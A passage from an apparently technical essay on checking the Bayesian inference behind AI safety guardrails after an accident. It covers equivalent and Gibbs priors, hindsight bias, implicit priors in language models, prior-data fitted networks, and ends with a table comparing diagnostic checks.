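Multiplying this prior by the likelihood gives back q. For the sampler that gives C a probability of 0.01, the calculation produces 82.5 for A, 8.25 for B and 0.02 for C. After normalising, the equivalent prior probability of C is about 0.00022. If the designers had chosen the equivalent prior, an exact sampler would have returned the same distribution. If the sampler never draws C, the equivalent prior gives C a probability of zero.

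With a finite set of hypotheses, this always works if each one assigns the log positive probability. With continuous hypotheses, the result may have an infinite total (that is, be improper), in which case no ordinary prior matches it.

The declared prior resolves the ambiguity. If the designers recorded a prior of 0.01 for C and the output implies 0.00022, the difference is inference error. The investigators can also compare several logs. According to Rendsburg and colleagues, the equivalent prior changes from one dataset to another exactly when no single prior could make all the sampler's answers correct. If the sampler's output on another log implies a prior of 0.01 for C, the sampler made an error on at least one of the logs, whatever prior the designers intended, because no single prior can match both outputs.

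Trained networks can fail in this way. Kühmichel and colleagues warn that a network's output on data unlike its training simulations may not correspond to any coherent Bayesian update of the model. Some other prior may still explain the output for a single log, so the incoherence may appear only when the investigators compare logs. But a sampler that drops C on every log is consistent across logs, so they can detect its error only by checking its output against the declared prior.

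Rendsburg and colleagues also summarise a sampler's behaviour over many datasets with what they call the Gibbs prior, the long-run distribution of hypotheses in an alternating chain like Geweke's. It equals the declared prior if the sampler is exact, and it can be calculated from draws alone.

They tried this on a model of financial returns with 100 hidden variables. A long Hamiltonian Monte Carlo run gave a Gibbs prior almost identical to the declared one. A variational approximation that treats the variables as independent gave a Gibbs prior concentrated on less extreme values, so using it was equivalent to assuming that large swings in volatility were less likely than under the declared prior. Each chain had 10,000 steps and took between 5 and 13 hours.

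A matching Gibbs prior does not prove that the sampler is exact. In one of their examples, with two hypotheses and three possible datasets, one sampler assigns probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5 to the first hypothesis on the three datasets, and another assigns 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. Both have a Gibbs prior of about 0.41 for that hypothesis. The Gibbs prior is also an average over simulated data, so it cannot show that the sampler was accurate on the log behind a particular miss.

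### Many small harmful hypotheses

The score bound can be misleading if harm is spread over many similar hypotheses. Suppose C is a family of 1,000 wiring faults, each with a prior of 0.00001 and a likelihood of 0.50. The bound for each fault is about 0.00046, so the investigators might not blame the sampler for missing the particular fault they found. But together the faults have a posterior probability of 0.316, and a sampler that misses all of them makes the same error as one that drops C.

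The investigators should therefore score the family as a whole, by multiplying its total prior probability by the average likelihood of members drawn from the prior. Here the score is 0.01 × 0.50 = 0.005. In a run of 1,000 draws, an exact sampler would return a member of the family about 316 times, but any particular fault would be absent from 73% of such runs.

Splitting C also affects the cautious rule. Each fault has a posterior probability of about 0.0003, so with an α of 0.0009 the rule drops all of them and uses a harm probability of 0.05. With exact inference, the cautious rule would then admit the action, while the average rule would block it. The guarantee still holds, but α must be small enough for the prior of the individual fault.

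### Hindsight

After an accident, people can easily invent a hypothesis that fits the log too well, such as "crossed wires that produce exactly these readings". Its likelihood is 1, but its prior should be 0.01 × 0.50, because crossed wires produce this log only half the time, so the score is still 0.0050. If the investigators raise the likelihood to 1 but keep the prior at 0.01, they double the score and the bound rises to 0.48.

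Including the harm in the data causes a similar mistake. With the original prior, it raises the posterior probability of C from 0.316 to 0.96. The guardrail did not have that information when it made its decision.

If the original model gives C a prior, the investigators should use it. Otherwise, they could estimate one by asking engineers who don't know about the accident to rate C along with several other faults. They could also apply the procedure to admissions that caused no harm. If the sampler fails the odds test just as often on those, it has a general fault, and its failure in this case is weaker evidence about what caused the harm.

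### Priors inside a language model

A guardrail that uses a language model to suggest and weigh hypotheses may have no declared prior. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) proposes that when a language model learns a task from examples in its prompt, it infers a hidden concept the examples share. On this account, the model has an implicit prior over concepts, and researchers have tried to recover such priors.

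*Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) does this by repeatedly using GPT-4's answers to build its next prompts. The experiments run 100 such chains on questions such as how long men live. If GPT-4 performs Bayesian inference, the answers should converge to its prior. But this procedure has much the same form as the chain behind the Gibbs prior. If GPT-4's inference is faulty, the recovered distribution will mix its prior with the inference errors that the investigators need to separate from it.

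*AutoElicit* (2024) tests this assumption. It estimates the prior and posterior implied by a language model's predictions, then checks whether the prior matches the one elicited by prompting the model directly and whether the posterior follows from Bayes' rule. The estimates assume that the predictions take a particular form, such as a linear relationship, so a poor fit may only mean that the language model uses a different form.

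The investigators can detect some errors without knowing the prior. If observations are independent given the hypothesis, Bayes' rule gives the same posterior in any order, so the investigators can shuffle them and see whether the harm estimate changes. If it does, the output is not the exact posterior of any model that treats the observations as conditionally independent. Xie and colleagues found that the order of examples mattered even for small networks trained on synthetic text. An estimate that stays the same could still come from a bad prior.

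Designers can avoid much of the problem by having the language model write down its prior in advance and running the inference in separate code. The prior may still be bad, but investigators can examine it.

### Networks that list no hypotheses

Some networks output a probability of harm directly, so there are no draws to score. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues, 2026) studies networks of this type, which are trained on simulated datasets and then predict an outcome for a new dataset in a single step. The paper divides their error into context error, which even exact inference has because the data are limited; prior error, which arises when real tasks differ from the simulated ones; and amortization error, which is the network's own inference error. Amortization error is undefined for tasks the prior cannot generate, because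 there is no exact posterior to compare with.

To measure amortization error, researchers built a realistic test model whose posterior they could approximate with 24 Markov chains per task. A network trained on that model was slightly less accurate than the Markov chain approximation, and most of the gap came from a small share of inputs.

For larger models without such a reference, they train several networks independently and compare their predictions. If error means the KL divergence from the exact prediction, then

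average error of the networks = error of their averaged prediction + gain from averaging

Averaging the networks' outputs reduces the error only when the networks disagree. For example, suppose the exact harm probability is 0.296 and two networks output 0.02 and 0.30. Their average error, measured as KL divergence from the exact probability, is 0.28 nats, and averaging their outputs removes 0.22 of it. If both output 0.02, the average error is 0.56 nats, but averaging removes none of it and comparing the networks doesn't reveal it.

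More training did not remove the disagreement. For one type of network, the share of test cases on which the networks chose different answers fell only from 9.1% to 7.6% once each had trained on more than about 10,000 datasets. Hülskamp and colleagues think the remaining disagreement probably concerns inputs that are rare under the prior, where a guardrail may most need to be accurate.

For a short log, the investigators can check the network by counting simulator runs, as in the million-run example for SBC. In 10,000 runs, about 158 would reproduce the valve log, and opening the valve would cause harm in about 47 of those, a rate of about 0.30. If the network had estimated 0.017, the difference would be strong evidence of inference error. Long logs almost never recur exactly, so the investigators would need to build a sampler with explicit hypotheses for the same model and use it as the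 reference.

### The checks compared

The table assumes that each check has enough simulations, draws or computing time to work as intended.

| Check | What it needs | What it detects | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation-based calibration | Prior, simulator and many sampler runs | Disagreement between simulator, model code and sampler | Errors on rare data or in untested quantities; model error |
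| Posterior SBC | Observed log, simulator and a sampler that accepts extra data | Inference error near the observed log | Hypotheses the sampler always drops; model error |
| Local classifier test | Many simulated pairs and the observed log | Inference error on that log, including dropped hypotheses | Hypotheses too rare to appear in training; model error |
| ESS and Pareto k | Scores and the sampler's probabilities | Uneven weights among the draws | Modes absent from the draws; model error |
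| Comparison of normalising constants | The sampler's average weight and an independent estimate of Z | Posterior mass in unvisited modes | Wrong proportions among visited modes; model error |
| Mode search | Scores, draws and a way to search | Modes that the sampler misses or underweights | Modes the search did not reach; model error |
| Known posteriors | Problems with exact or reference posteriors | The size of the inference error on those problems | Inference error on larger or different problems |
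| Prior predictive check | Simulator and real data | Data that are improbable under the model | Errors that leave the data looking ordinary |
| Posterior predictive check | Posterior draws, simulator and real data | Poor fit after inference | Wrong hypotheses that fit well; sampler errors that hide a poor fit |
| Comparison of data summaries | Summary network, simulated data and real data | Data unlike the training simulations | Faults in features that the summaries leave out |
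| Score bound | A named hypothesis, its score and the scores of the draws | Posterior mass absent from the draws | Other missed hypotheses; a wrong prior or likelihood |
| Odds test | Scores, plus the sampler's probabilities or many draws | Wrong relative weights, whatever Z is | Hypotheses outside the comparison; model error |
| Recomputed decision | The same model and a reference sampler | Inference error that changed the decision | Modes the reference also missed; model error |
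| Equivalent priors | Likelihoods and the sampler's probabilities on several logs | Answers that no single prior can explain | A sampler that is exact for the wrong prior |
| Disagreement between networks | Several independently trained networks | Errors that differ between networks | Errors that all the networks share |
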